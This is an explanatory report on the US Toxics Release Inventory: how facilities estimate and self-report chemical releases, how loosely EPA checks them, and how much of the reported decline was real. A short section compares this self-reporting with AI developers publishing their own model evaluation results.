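# The Toxics Release Inventory as a precedent for unverified self-reported risk data

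## What is the Toxics Release Inventory?

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public database of toxic chemical releases in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiles it from reports by factories, mines and power plants. For every year since 1987, each covered facility has had to report its releases, meaning the pounds of each listed chemical it put into the air, into water or onto land, or sent away for disposal. The facility works out these quantities itself, often by estimate, and EPA publishes them with little checking.

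More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. They handled a total of 34.6 billion pounds of listed chemicals as waste. They recycled, treated or burned for energy about 90% of it and released the rest, well over three billion pounds, mostly to land on their own sites. Reported releases have fallen steeply since the inventory began, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was real and whether publishing the data caused it.

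### Origins

In December 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate, an extremely toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. EPA puts the toll at 3,000 dead and 200,000 injured in its answers to common questions, and thousands more people died later from exposure. In August 1985, a chemical release at a similar plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent over 100 people to the hospital (EPA, 2015). Americans who lived near chemical plants began asking what was inside them, but usually nobody could tell them.

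In October 1985, David Sarokin and Warren Muir, researchers at the New York environmental research group INFORM, argued in a *New York Times* opinion piece that the country had too little data on toxic waste and should collect it nationally. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) traces how the idea became law. Sarokin and Muir explained the need for data to congressional staff. Ronald Outen, a Senate committee staffer, took up the idea of making companies disclose their routine releases and helped turn it into legislative language. Senators Robert Stafford, Frank Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen did most of the negotiating. The provision became section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, a late addition that drew little notice at the time.

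Neither EPA nor most environmental groups cared much for the Toxics Release Inventory. Publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties, and it meant more paperwork for an agency that already had too much. But conventional regulation was moving very slowly. By 1986, Graham and Miller point out, federal regulators had finalized testing rules for only 26 existing chemicals and had found only one class, the chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans, to pose an unreasonable risk. The National Research Council concluded in the same period that the country had no coherent picture of where its most important toxic chemicals went.

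Bhopal was an accident, and most of the 1986 Act deals with preparing for accidents, but the inventory, which Section 313 established, mainly covers ordinary operations. Graham and Miller describe the releases it discloses as "generally intentional and lawful". A plant that stored a large tank of deadly gas and never leaked any would report a release of close to zero, however dangerous the tank was to the town.

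Congress widened the inventory in the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. Facilities now also had to report how much chemical waste they recycled, burned for energy or treated, and what they had done to generate less of it (which the law calls source reduction). These figures help in interpreting a fall in releases. Graham and Miller used them to show that manufacturers' releases fell by 28% between 1991 and 1999 while the total waste from their production rose by 5%. By the companies' own figures, factories were sending their waste to different places rather than producing less of it, though they produced less per unit of output, since manufacturing grew by 48% over the same years.

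### Who has to report

A facility must report a chemical if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees (20,000 hours of work a year), and handles more of the chemical in a year than the reporting threshold.

Congress originally covered only manufacturing and gave EPA the power to add or remove industries. The main changes since then, according to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, were the addition of seven sectors in 1997 and natural gas processing in 2021. Metal mines, electric power plants, hazardous waste treatment sites and federal facilities now report alongside chemical plants. Coverage depends on industry code, and EPA (2025) lists the exceptions for some codes in the Federal Register. EPA can also require individual facilities to report. Since the 2022 reporting year, 29 facilities have had to report ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic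 sterilizing gas, regardless of their industry or number of employees, according to *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), a guide for reporting companies by the consultancy ALL4.

For most chemicals, the reporting threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the facility manufactures or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it "otherwise uses" it. Manufacturing includes importing. Processing roughly means putting the chemical into a product, and "otherwise using" it covers cases such as cleaning machine parts with a solvent. The thresholds apply to each chemical separately, so a plant may have to report one substance but not another.

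These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a facility handles, not the amount it releases. A metal shop that cleans parts with 9,000 pounds of solvent and lets all of it evaporate does not have to report that solvent. A paint factory that blends 30,000 pounds of the same solvent into its products and loses 50 pounds does. If the metal shop used and evaporated 11,000 pounds the year before, its entry in the database drops from 11,000 pounds to nothing, although it released only 2,000 pounds less. EPA warns users of its data files that other facilities nearby may be releasing toxic chemicals without having to report, and that a facility that does report may leave out chemicals it handles in quantities below the threshold.

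Some substances do harm in much smaller amounts or stay in the environment for a very long time. EPA classes these as chemicals of special concern and gives them lower reporting thresholds. Facilities report dioxins, for example, in grams.

### The list of chemicals

When Graham and Miller wrote in 2001, the list held more than 600 chemicals. By March 2026, EPA counted 799 individual chemicals and 33 chemical categories. To be listed, a chemical should generally cause cancer or other chronic illness, serious short-term harm to health, or serious harm to the environment. The list still leaves out some toxic chemicals that US companies use.

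Most of the list's recent growth comes from PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), man-made chemicals that break down very slowly and build up in the human body. In the 2020 National Defense Authorization Act, Congress directed EPA to add new PFAS every year under set criteria. The list had 189 PFAS for the 2023 reporting year and 196 for 2024, as JD Supra reported. EPA (2025) announced nine more in January 2025. EPA added the latest, sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate, in February 2026 after finalizing a toxicity value for it. EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* puts the new total at 206. Companies had to start tracking the chemical on January 1, 2026, with a threshold of 100 pounds, and their first reports are due on July 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

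Although the list included 189 PFAS for 2023, only 61 facilities nationwide reported managing PFAS waste, totaling 1.6 million pounds, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). One likely reason is an exemption that had let facilities ignore a listed PFAS if it made up only a small fraction of a mixture. EPA has ended that exemption for PFAS by classifying them as chemicals of special concern, so the number of facilities reporting may well rise even if industry's use of PFAS doesn't change.

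### The forms and their publication

A facility fills in a separate Form R, the standard report, for each chemical. It reports the pounds that left through stacks and the pounds that escaped by other routes, such as leaks and evaporation (fugitive emissions). It also reports the pounds it discharged to water, put in landfills, injected underground, or shipped elsewhere, with the destination of each shipment. Since the 1990 Act, the form has also had entries for recycling, energy recovery, treatment, source reduction, and waste from one-off events such as spills.

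Form A is a short alternative to the long form, on which a facility certifies that it qualifies and gives no release quantities. It qualifies if it manufactured, processed or used no more than one million pounds of the chemical and released, treated, recycled or burned no more than 500 pounds in total. Chemicals of special concern always require the long form. A researcher who adds up the releases in the database misses up to 500 pounds for each Form A, which is little for zinc from a steel mill but could be a lot for a more toxic chemical.

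Facilities must submit their reports for each calendar year by July 1 of the next year. EPA then publishes the data in stages. It released the preliminary figures for 2024 on August 5, 2025, five weeks after the deadline, and EPA (2025) describes them as data "as submitted by facilities". The reporting software had caught some typing errors by then, but EPA was still contacting facilities about suspicious entries. EPA releases a revised dataset in the autumn and later publishes the National Analysis, its yearly summary of the trends. The analysis for 2023 appeared in August 2025, more than two and a half years after the January 2023 releases it covers.

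Anyone can search the figures by facility or download the full dataset. Some of the most effective publishing has come from outside government. In April 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website described by Graham and Miller that cost about $450,000 to set up. Visitors who typed in a zip code got a list of the industrial polluters in their county, a summary of the health evidence on the chemicals, and a pre-written fax to the company's president. The site could also produce rankings of polluters that had previously taken a reporter months to compile. Almost immediately, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers' Association warned its members that they would have to make further cuts.

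### No limits, and pounds instead of risk

Section 313 requires companies to report their releases but does not limit them. A company violates it by failing to report or by reporting falsely. Limits come from other statutes, such as the Clean Air Act, and from the permits that regulators issue under them. EPA argues that publicity gives companies "a strong incentive" to do better without being ordered to, but the evidence for this is contested.

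The inventory also doesn't measure harm. It counts pounds, but a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. The danger also depends heavily on whether the chemical goes up a chimney beside a school or into a lined landfill miles from the nearest house. A national total counts every pound equally. Graham and Miller report that from 1995 to 1999, releases of all listed chemicals fell by 7% and releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16%. Among the carcinogens, releases of dichloromethane fell by 40%, while those of styrene rose by 26% and formaldehyde by 22%. Whether the public was safer at the end depends on how toxic each chemical is and who was breathing it, and facilities report neither on Form R.

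Even as a count of pounds, the total can move for reasons that have little to do with how cleanly a factory runs. In the years after 1995, land disposal of metals rose by 185 million pounds while shipments of metals to recyclers fell by 169 million. EPA officials contacted some of the facilities with the largest shipments and learned that a major recycler had raised its prices, so the facilities had switched to landfill. Metal sent for recycling doesn't count as a release and metal sent to a landfill does, so a change in one company's price list pushed up the national figure. (The metal did end up in the ground, so the increase was real enough. It just says little about the factories.)

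EPA knows this and offers a separate tool, the Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators model, which EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* presents as a way to compare the potential impacts of releases. When EPA announced the 2023 analysis, however, it led with falling pounds, including a 21% drop in releases over ten years, and a senior official took them as proof that industry "continues to improve its environmental performance". People who want risk figures have had to look elsewhere. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the agency's separate estimates of cancer risk, which communities had relied on for decades, were missing that year.

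### Why AI comes in

AI companies now publish risk data about their own products too. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, typically runs capability evaluations to test what the model can do. The relevant ones here assess whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by giving useful advice on making a biological weapon. The developer then publishes the results in a system card, a document about that model. Some developers are legally required to do this and others choose to. In either case, the company that wants to sell the model designs or selects many of the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, much as a factory estimates its own releases and fills in its own Form R.

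Outsiders have had almost four decades to compare the inventory's figures with independent measurements, while AI evaluation results have nothing like that history. Writers on AI policy have drawn on general research about disclosure rules, but no published work appears to compare the inventory directly with AI evaluation results. The analogy therefore seems untested in print, and it could fail in obvious ways. For example, someone else can in principle measure a pound of solvent, but it is much less clear what the equivalent quantity would be for a model's ability to help with a weapon.

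## How does a factory arrive at its figure, and who checks it?

A facility employee or hired consultant spends 22 to 36 hours on each form, according to EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), the manual for reporting companies. The facility doesn't have to measure anything specifically for the form.

Section 313(g)(2), found in the U.S. Code under *Toxic chemical release forms*, sets the rule. A facility may use "readily available data" that it collects under other laws, such as the results of stack tests for an air permit. If it has no such data, it may give "reasonable estimates of the amounts involved". The section does not require monitoring beyond what other laws demand. The 1990 Act has a similar rule for the waste figures, and its text, on the legal site Counsel Stack, calls for reasonable estimates "based on best engineering judgment".

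The statute says a company "may" use monitoring data it already has, but EPA says it must, unless it knows the data are unrepresentative. The company also can't use a less accurate method when it has more accurate data. The standard is otherwise loose, since the statute sets no margin of error and the form has no column for one.

### The four methods

The most direct method is measurement. An instrument in a stack or discharge pipe records the concentration of the chemical, and the facility multiplies that by the volume of gas or water that flowed past during the year. Some instruments run continuously. Otherwise, the facility takes occasional samples and assumes the rest of the year was the same. Few facilities measure what leaves their smokestacks, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that examined the inventory in 2021.

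In a mass balance, the facility adds up how much of the chemical came in, subtracts everything it can account for elsewhere, and reports the rest as a release. A full balance must also count any of the chemical that the facility made, used up in reactions or still had in stock at the end of the year. The method is cheap because it mostly uses purchase records, stock counts and waste invoices that the company keeps anyway.

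An emission factor is an average ratio of pollution to activity, such as pounds of solvent evaporated per pound used. The facility looks up the factor for its type of process and multiplies it by its own activity for the year. EPA publishes a large collection of factors called AP-42, trade associations publish others, and some facilities work out their own for particular pieces of equipment. A published factor describes an average plant, so it may be a poor guide to a particular one. For example, the factor stays the same whether a plant's seal is leaking or has been repaired.

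The published factors may also be wrong on average. In 2006 EPA's Office of Inspector General concluded that emission factors had "significantly underestimated" pollution from several industries. ProPublica, which reported that finding, wrote that some factories may be releasing twice as much as the factors predict and that most of the factors were decades old. EPA has since warned that many of them should "only be used as a last resort", but it still accepts them from facilities that have no better data.

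Most of the rest is engineering calculation, which ranges from published physics formulas to professional judgment. An engineer might calculate how much solvent evaporates from a tank using the temperature and the liquid's properties. For rainwater running off a site, EPA suggests calculating the flow as Q = A × C × I, where A is the land area, C is the fraction of rain that runs off instead of soaking in, and I is the rainfall intensity. Multiplying Q by the chemical's concentration in the water gives the release.

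These calculations often depend on one uncertain number. In an example from EPA's manual, 2,000 pounds of benzene leak from a shallow underground pipe and 30% of it evaporates, so the facility reports 600 pounds to air and 1,400 pounds to land. The example provides the 30% figure, which a real facility would have to work out or guess. Todd Cloud, a consultant who has worked for both industry and environmental groups, told ProPublica that the data is often "80% math and 20% art".

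### A worked example

Take an invented paint factory that buys 50,000 pounds of a solvent in a year. Its production records show that 46,000 pounds left in cans of paint, and its waste contractor took away another 2,500 pounds. If the factory held the same stock of solvent at the end of the year as at the start, its mass balance is:

50,000 − 46,000 − 2,500 = 1,500 pounds released to air

Now suppose there is a published emission factor for this kind of paint mixing, equal to 0.05 pounds released to air per pound of solvent used. Then the answer is:

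50,000 × 0.05 = 2,500 pounds released to air

That is two-thirds more, for the same factory in the same year.

The mass balance has the advantage of using the factory's own records, but it finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. If the product figure is off by 2%, perhaps because workers slightly overfill the cans, the error is 920 pounds, or 61% of the estimated release. The true release could then be from 580 to 2,420 pounds, and the top of that range is very close to the emission factor estimate.

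The percentage error in the release estimate is the percentage error in the product figure times the ratio of product to release, which here is 46,000 to 1,500, or about 31. The method works much better when most of the chemical escapes. Suppose another invented plant buys 50,000 pounds of solvent for cleaning, sends 5,000 pounds away as waste and lets 45,000 pounds evaporate. A 2% error in its purchase records is 1,000 pounds, which changes the release estimate by only about 2%.

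Even with measurements, the paint factory might still have to estimate part of its figure. Say a contractor tests the main vent and finds 0.2 pounds of solvent an hour. Over 6,000 operating hours this comes to 1,200 pounds, if the day of the test was typical. But vapor from valves and open mixing tanks may escape through doors and windows, and the factory would have to estimate that some other way.

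EPA rules out emission factors where more accurate data exist, so the lawful figure depends on whether the factory's records count as more accurate. That is hard to say with a 2% uncertainty in the product figure, and the factory could probably defend either 1,500 or 2,500 pounds. It would have a much weaker case if it ignored good test results from its air permit, which EPA lists among the errors that can bring a penalty.

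The choice of method also affects the trend. If the factory used the emission factor one year and the mass balance the next, its reported release would fall by 40% even if its actual release stayed the same, which would be a paper reduction. EPA doesn't require facilities to redo earlier years when they adopt a new method, so the inconsistency can stay in the data indefinitely.

### What readers of the form can see

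Next to each release, the facility enters a code for the method behind it:

| Code | Method |
|---|---|
| M1 | Continuous monitoring |
| M2 | Periodic or random monitoring |
| C | Mass balance |
| E1 | Published emission factor |
| E2 | Emission factor specific to the site |
| O | Other, including engineering calculations and judgment |

The code only describes the method that accounts for the largest part of the total. In one of EPA's examples, a facility estimates 40% of its stack emissions from tests, 30% from a mass balance and 30% from published factors. The correct code is M2, for periodic monitoring. A researcher who used the codes to count measured releases would include this whole figure, although nobody had measured 60% of it. The codes can also make a figure look less solid than it is. A facility that fully monitors the gas entering its pollution filter, and then applies an estimated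 removal rate, has to enter the code O.

EPA generally asks for no more than two significant figures, unless the underlying data support more. For most chemicals, half a pound or less becomes zero. A facility can also report a release of under 1,000 pounds as a range: 1 to 10 pounds, 11 to 499, or 500 to 999. Some of the public data tools then show the middle of the range, as 5, 250 or 750 pounds. Two plants that released 12 pounds and 490 pounds could both appear in the data at 250. (Chemicals of special concern don't get this option, and facilities report most of them down to a tenth of a pound if their data are good enough.)

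For metal compounds, facilities report only the weight of the metal, not its chemical form. This matters for chromium because hexavalent chromium is a potent carcinogen and trivalent chromium is not. A few companies told ProPublica that they released none of the hexavalent form but had no way to show this in their reports. When EPA models the health risk, it assumes that some of the total is hexavalent.

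An outsider can't redo the facility's calculation either, because Form R doesn't show how much of the chemical the facility made, processed or used. A neighbor of the paint factory could see 1,500 pounds to air with a code C, and 2,500 pounds of waste, but not the 50,000 pounds bought or the 46,000 pounds sold. The form does give the largest amount on site at any one time, but only in broad bands such as 10,000 to 99,999 pounds. In 1986 Congress ordered a National Academy of Sciences study of mass balance data, partly to learn how useful such data would be for judging the accuracy of reported releases. Forty years later the form still doesn't include the quantities needed to check a facility's figure. The worksheets stay at the facility, although Oregon requires companies to submit theirs for its own state inventory.

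### Signing and filing

A senior manager has to certify on every form that the amounts are "accurate based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer", in the federal wording reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions*. A manager whose plant has never tested its stacks can therefore sign honestly, as long as the estimate was reasonable given the data the preparer had.

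Since 2013 facilities have had to file through EPA's online system, TRI-MEweb, unless they are claiming a trade secret. The software sorts problems into critical errors, potential errors and data quality alerts. Only critical errors block submission. The facility is supposed to review the others but can submit the form anyway. The software can also copy some of last year's entries into this year's form, which saves time but makes it easy to carry a mistake forward.

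Electronic filing removed one source of error, the typing in of paper reports. About 10% of reports for the 2004 reporting year still came in on paper, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Program Information*. At that time EPA sent each facility a copy of its data as entered, with possible errors marked, and carried out a technical audit of selected forms.

### EPA's checks

EPA now contacts facilities in two rounds a year, according to its web page *TRI Data Quality Process*, last updated in January 2026. The summer round is mainly meant to protect the National Analysis. In that round, staff contact the facilities with the largest releases to air or water, the largest releases of toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things, the highest risk scores, or the biggest changes since the year before.

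The spring round covers oddities that vary from year to year. A plant might hold a large stock of a volatile chemical but report almost no release to air, or report exactly the same quantities two years in a row. EPA may also ask why a facility reports to another environmental program but not to the inventory. Separately, staff follow up with facilities that reported last year but not this year.

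An EPA official told ProPublica that staff contact hundreds of facilities. Most reporting facilities, which together file roughly 80,000 forms a year, are therefore not contacted. Focusing on the largest releases and changes is a sensible way to keep the national total accurate, but it is less useful to people who live near a plant with moderate releases and a moderate error in its report.

The checks also mostly compare one reported figure with another, so they usually catch a misplaced decimal point but can miss an error repeated every year. If a facility always multiplies its real output by an emission factor that is half what it should be, its figures will be too low but will look plausible next to each other. Finding that error requires reviewing the calculation or measuring emissions at the site, and EPA doesn't routinely do either, apart from occasional site surveys.

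When EPA staff do question a figure, the facility decides whether it was wrong and files any correction itself. In at least one case, EPA queried a Boeing plant in Oregon about chromium figures that were far too high, and appears to have accepted the company's assurance that they were accurate.

Reporters have sometimes found errors that EPA's checks had missed or left uncorrected. ProPublica tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk and asked them to confirm what they had reported for 2014 to 2018. Of the 109 that responded, 29% found mistakes. The error rate across the whole inventory can't be inferred from this figure, because a list of the highest apparent risks will tend to include facilities that overstated their releases. ProPublica also points out that companies are much more willing to correct a figure that makes them look worse than they are.

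It is hard to tell from outside whether EPA checks less than it used to. Its current web page lists the same criteria for contacting facilities as the January 2021 version, *TRI Data Quality*. The older version described "phone calls" where the new one has "checks", and only the older one mentioned a telephone hotline for companies with questions. But the 2026 manual gives an email address for questions about the rules, so EPA may have moved from phone to email. The rewording is therefore weak evidence that it contacts fewer facilities.

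### What the Inspector General found

EPA is good at getting late forms in. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis Are 99 Percent* (2020) examined reporting for 2013 to 2017. Each year, 800 to 2,000 facilities filed between the July deadline and mid-October, when EPA freezes the data for the National Analysis. These facilities accounted for about 5% of the pounds released. Less than 0.5% arrived after the freeze, which the auditors credited partly to EPA's reminders. "99 percent complete" means 99% of what facilities eventually reported. The auditors did not look for facilities that should have reported but never did.

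The same audit found much weaker control over one part of the calculation. Many factories send wastewater containing listed chemicals to a municipal sewage plant, which doesn't have to report to the inventory. The factory therefore has to report what became of the chemical after it arrived. EPA supplies default percentages for how much the sewage plant treats, sends to landfill or releases. A factory with better information can replace these with its own figures without sending EPA any evidence.

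From 2014 to 2017, factories used their own percentages in about 35% of these transfers. This lowered the reported releases by a net 3.4 million pounds, or about 19%. In the 2017 data alone, the auditors found over 800 cases of factories sending the same chemical to the same sewage plant but using different percentages. In one case, two factories sent lead to the same plant, and one reported that the plant released 37% of it while the other reported 100%. The plant treats all its lead the same way, so at least one of the factories must have been wrong.

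The edits may have made the data more accurate overall, since a factory with monitoring results should replace the default. But EPA could not tell which edits were improvements. It agreed to start reviewing unusual percentages every year, with a target date of July 2021.

During an audit, the Inspector General's staff noticed that EPA's published totals didn't match figures the agency had given them separately. Acting Inspector General Charles Sheehan issued a public warning in April 2019, *Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed to the Public Are Inaccurate* (Sheehan, 2019). Some totals for 2013 to 2017 left out chemicals released from sewage plants.

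This error came from EPA, not from the facilities' reports. Alexandra Dapolito Dunn, who headed the office responsible, explained it two weeks later (Dunn 2019, *Response to Management Alert Report*). Before 2013, EPA assumed by default that sewage plants destroyed all the nonmetallic chemicals they received. It then switched to removal rates from experiments, but two of the ready-made searches in its public database still used the old assumption. They missed between 24 and 31 million pounds a year, less than 1% of the national total.

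Dunn thought the warning may have overstated the harm. Anyone could still look up the individual forms, which the fault didn't affect, and EPA had fixed both searches by March 20, before the warning came out. Sheehan (2019), in *OIG Reply to EPA's Response to Management Alert*, accepted her response in July, and the 2020 audit confirmed the fix on a sample of the data. The effect on the national total was small, but the fault affected five years of data and came to light only because auditors studying late reports happened to compare two totals.

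### Revisions

A facility can revise its forms at any time, for any year back to 1991. It chooses from a list of reasons: new monitoring data, new emission factors, new data on concentrations, a recalculation, or "other". It can also withdraw a form, for example because the facility never reached the reporting threshold, which removes the form's contents and original filing date.

The database has to accept corrections, but outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one. ProPublica cites reporting by *The Intercept* that several facilities edited their figures for ethylene oxide after EPA concluded that the gas was 30 times more carcinogenic than previously thought, and much of the reported problem disappeared. The new figures may have been right. But facilities only have to keep copies of their reports for three years, so the original calculations for older data may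 no longer exist to compare with the new ones.

### Penalties

EPA can impose civil penalties for wrong figures as well as missing ones. It gives four examples of errors that may lead to a penalty: failing to use the most readily available information, leaving out a major source of emissions, making arithmetic or typing mistakes that compromise the accuracy of the data, and making other errors that seriously reduce the data's usefulness. The last applies particularly when the facility has no record of how it reached the figure and can't explain it, so a company with a poor estimate is much safer if it kept a record of its calculations.

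ProPublica reports that penalties for inventory violations are almost always for failing to report. It talked to several former regulators but gives no count of cases, so the evidence is thin, though there is a plausible explanation. To prove that a facility should have reported, EPA mainly needs records showing that the facility handled more than the threshold amount of the chemical. But it needs some idea of the real release to prove that a reported figure was wrong, and usually nobody has measured that release. An inspector who believed that the paint factory had released 2,500 pounds would have to show that 1,500 was an unreasonable estimate, which would be difficult when a 2% error in the production records could explain most of the gap.

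The incentives to correct a mistake are mixed. EPA can penalize a company over a correction unless the change reflects new information or a better method, so correcting a typing error carries some risk. But its Audit Policy can reduce or cancel penalties for companies that promptly find, disclose and fix their own violations, and a separate policy offers similar relief to facilities with 100 or fewer employees. A facility that discovers it never reported a chemical is in a worse position, because EPA counts the new form as late. Had it reported a tenth of the true amount, it could file a revision and give "recalculation" as the reason.

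## How far did reported releases fall, and how much of the fall was on paper?

Reported releases from US manufacturers roughly halved during the inventory's first dozen years. The percentages that people quote differ mainly because they cover different years, chemicals and industries:

| Years | Reported fall | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1995 | 45% | Manufacturers |
| 1988–1999 | 46% | Manufacturers, and only chemicals listed throughout |
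| 1988–2005 | 58% | Only industries covered and chemicals listed throughout |
| 1998–2004 | 45% | All covered industries, including mines and power plants |
| 2013–2023 | 21% | All covered industries, including mines and power plants |

The figure for 1988 to 1995 comes from Fung and O'Rourke's *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, in the *California Law Review*, gives a nearly identical 44% without an end year, so it probably covers about the same period. The 46% comes from Graham and Miller and probably belongs to a different series, so the small gap between it and the 1995 figure is weak evidence that releases hardly moved in the late 1990s. In Graham and Miller's series, releases fell by 37% from 1988 to 1993 and then by about 2% a year, so the fall would have reached only about 40% by 1995.

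EPA's 58% is the best of these figures for a long trend, because it counts only the chemicals that have had the same definition since 1988 and the industries that have reported since then. On this basis, releases fell by 1.74 billion pounds, from about 3.0 billion to about 1.26 billion. But EPA's *2005 TRI Public Data Release eReport* (2007) gives a headline total of almost 4.34 billion pounds for 2005. Comparing that with the 3.0 billion for 1988 would suggest that releases had risen by 45%.

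The gap comes from chemicals and industries that EPA added after 1988. In 1999, for example, 108 metal mines reported 4.0 billion pounds, while about 20,700 manufacturers reported 2.3 billion. The mines had been disposing of this kind of waste before, but only started reporting it for 1998. A fair comparison over time therefore has to cover the same chemicals and industries in every year.

Environmental Protection's *EPA Reports Overall Decrease In Toxic Chemicals Released Into Environment* (2006) attributes the other 45% figure in the table to EPA officials. That figure is measured from the first year that the mines reported. The older industries' releases fell much less over roughly the same period. If the 46% and 58% figures are comparable, those releases fell from 54% to 42% of the 1988 level between 1999 and 2005, a fall of 22%. EPA's latest figure, 21% for the decade to 2023, also includes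 the mines and power plants, so it can't simply be added to the 58%.

A constant list leaves out chemicals added later, and EPA added almost 300 in 1995. For the chemicals on the expanded list, air emissions and underground injection each fell by more than 20% from 1995 to 1999, but discharges to surface water rose by 32% and land disposal at other sites rose by 46%. The 1988 list would exclude any part of these changes that came from the new chemicals.

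The national total also combines industries with very different trends. From 1988 to 1999, releases fell by 56% in chemical manufacturing and by only 8% in primary metals, but rose by 62% in the food and beverage industry. A single site can reverse the national trend for a year. Releases rose by 5% in 2002, but *Toxic Activism*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation think tank, points out that they would have fallen by 3% without one copper smelter. The smelter had closed, and dismantling it created waste that the owner had to report.

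### How a total can fall on paper

The simplest cause of a paper reduction is a new estimation method, like the one that cut the hypothetical paint factory's figure by 40%. New methods can also raise reported releases. Graham and Miller report that in 1994 the pulp and paper industry's trade association changed how it estimated methanol, and some mills' reported air emissions rose about tenfold.

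Revisions to earlier reports may also explain part of the decline. John Dombrowski, then associate director of EPA's inventory division, suggested this at a workshop whose papers and discussions appear in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004).

Reported releases can also fall because a company changes what it calls its waste. If a plant sends 40,000 pounds of metal sludge to a landfill one year and to a recycling firm the next, its reported release falls by 40,000 pounds. The reduction is real if the firm recovers the metal, but only on paper if the firm leaves the sludge in a yard. Graham and Miller describe a different kind of relabelling, where a facility reports an activity as on-site recycling one year and treats it as part of the production process the next. This lowers the facility's reported waste but not its releases.

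*Tracking Toxic Chemical Pollution* (Orum 1992), a memo to reporters from a coalition of environmental groups, adds two more ways that releases could fall only on paper. A facility can redesignate its main business so that the rules no longer cover it, or EPA can take a chemical off the list. By then, EPA had received nearly 50 petitions to remove chemicals. Using a constant list, which leaves the removed chemicals out of every year, corrects for the removals but not for relabeled waste or facilities that change their industry code.

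Government decisions can have the same effect on a much larger scale. *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*, by the advocacy group OMB Watch, cites EPA's analysis that the national fall in 2004 came mainly from new reporting standards for mining. Without that change, reported releases would have risen slightly. The 45% fall since 1998 therefore includes pounds that mines no longer had to count.

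When a factory ships waste to someone else's landfill, the waste still counts as a release, so the factory's on-site figure falls but its total doesn't. Waste shipped for treatment drops out of the total. Shipments to other companies' landfills can't explain much of the national fall, because Graham and Miller's series already includes them. Off-site releases rose by only 4% from 1988 to 1999, while the total fell by 46%. They were a small part of the total, still only about 12% in 2005, according to EPA's *2005 TRI Public Data Release* (2007).

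A factory can also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. Its release of the listed chemical actually falls, but the people living downwind may be no safer. The original list left many possible substitutes unlisted because Congress had combined two lists that New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes. There seems to be no national count of such swaps.

### Asking the factories

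Environmental groups doubted the falling figures from the start. In August 1990 the National Wildlife Federation published *Phantom Reductions*, by Poje and Horowitz, which Orum lists among the surveys that found few real reductions. Orum gives numbers only for a similar report by another group, the Citizens Fund. It found that only 13 of the top 50 facilities reporting reductions between 1988 and 1989 could attribute them to an investment in preventing or controlling pollution.

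Some of the other 37 reductions may still have been real. Orum counts lower production as a phantom reduction, but a factory that makes half as much paint may well release half as much solvent. Less solvent then goes into the air, even though the factory is no cleaner and its releases may rise again when business picks up. A worwho tightens a leaking valve also reduces releases without much investment. And one would expect to find big recalculations at facilities whose releases fell very sharply in a single year, so 13 out of 50 is a poor guide to industry as a whole.

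Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, used a telephone survey by the Hampshire Research Institute to examine what caused the reductions that facilities had reported, including how much came from changes in plant operations and production levels. Graham and Miller cite a study covering 1991 to 1994, very probably this one, which found that half of the reductions were only on paper.

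That half refers to all waste, not just releases. A plant that stops reporting its recycling reduces its waste on paper but leaves its releases unchanged, so the paper share for releases could have been quite different. The result also appears to cover only reductions, some of which would be offset in the national total by increases on paper elsewhere, like those at the pulp mills. On the other hand, the paper share may be understated, because a company that only recalculated its figure has some reason to tell a researcher that it made a real reduction.

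### Reports that vanish below the threshold

When a facility drops below the reporting threshold but keeps releasing a chemical, as the metal shop did, the reported total falls by more than actual releases do. In an invented example, ten plants each use 12,000 pounds of a solvent for cleaning and release 3,000 pounds. The next year, four of them cut their use to 9,500 pounds, just below the federal threshold of 10,000. Their releases fall in proportion, to 2,375 pounds each, but the four plants no longer have to report them.

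| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds released | 30,000 | 27,500 | 8% |
| Pounds reported | 30,000 | 18,000 | 40% |

Of the 12,000 pounds that disappeared from the reports, 2,500 were a real reduction and 9,500 were on paper.

The federal forms can't show how often this happens, because facilities don't report how much of a chemical they use or why they stopped reporting it. Massachusetts requires facilities to report their use under its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, and the state's form has an optional question about why a facility stopped reporting a chemical. Lori Snyder, then at Harvard, used these answers to estimate the missing releases in a paper for the 2004 workshop, and published the research in 2008 under the name Bennear.

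From 1990 to 1999, Snyder found, 1,092 Massachusetts facilities filed 23,200 chemical reports. In 3,758 cases a facility reported a chemical one year but not the next. It gave a reason in 1,271 of these cases:

| Reason for no longer reporting | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Use below the threshold but above zero | 66% |
| Chemical not used this year | 8% |
| Substituted a different chemical | 7% |
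| Use eliminated without a substitute | 5% |
| Decline in business | 2% |
| Other, most often because the state had delisted the chemical | 12% |

Two-thirds of the facilities that answered were still using the chemical. Only 7% said they had substituted another one, which suggests that complete substitution explains few of the discontinued reports. However, a plant could also replace part of its use and keep reporting the rest.

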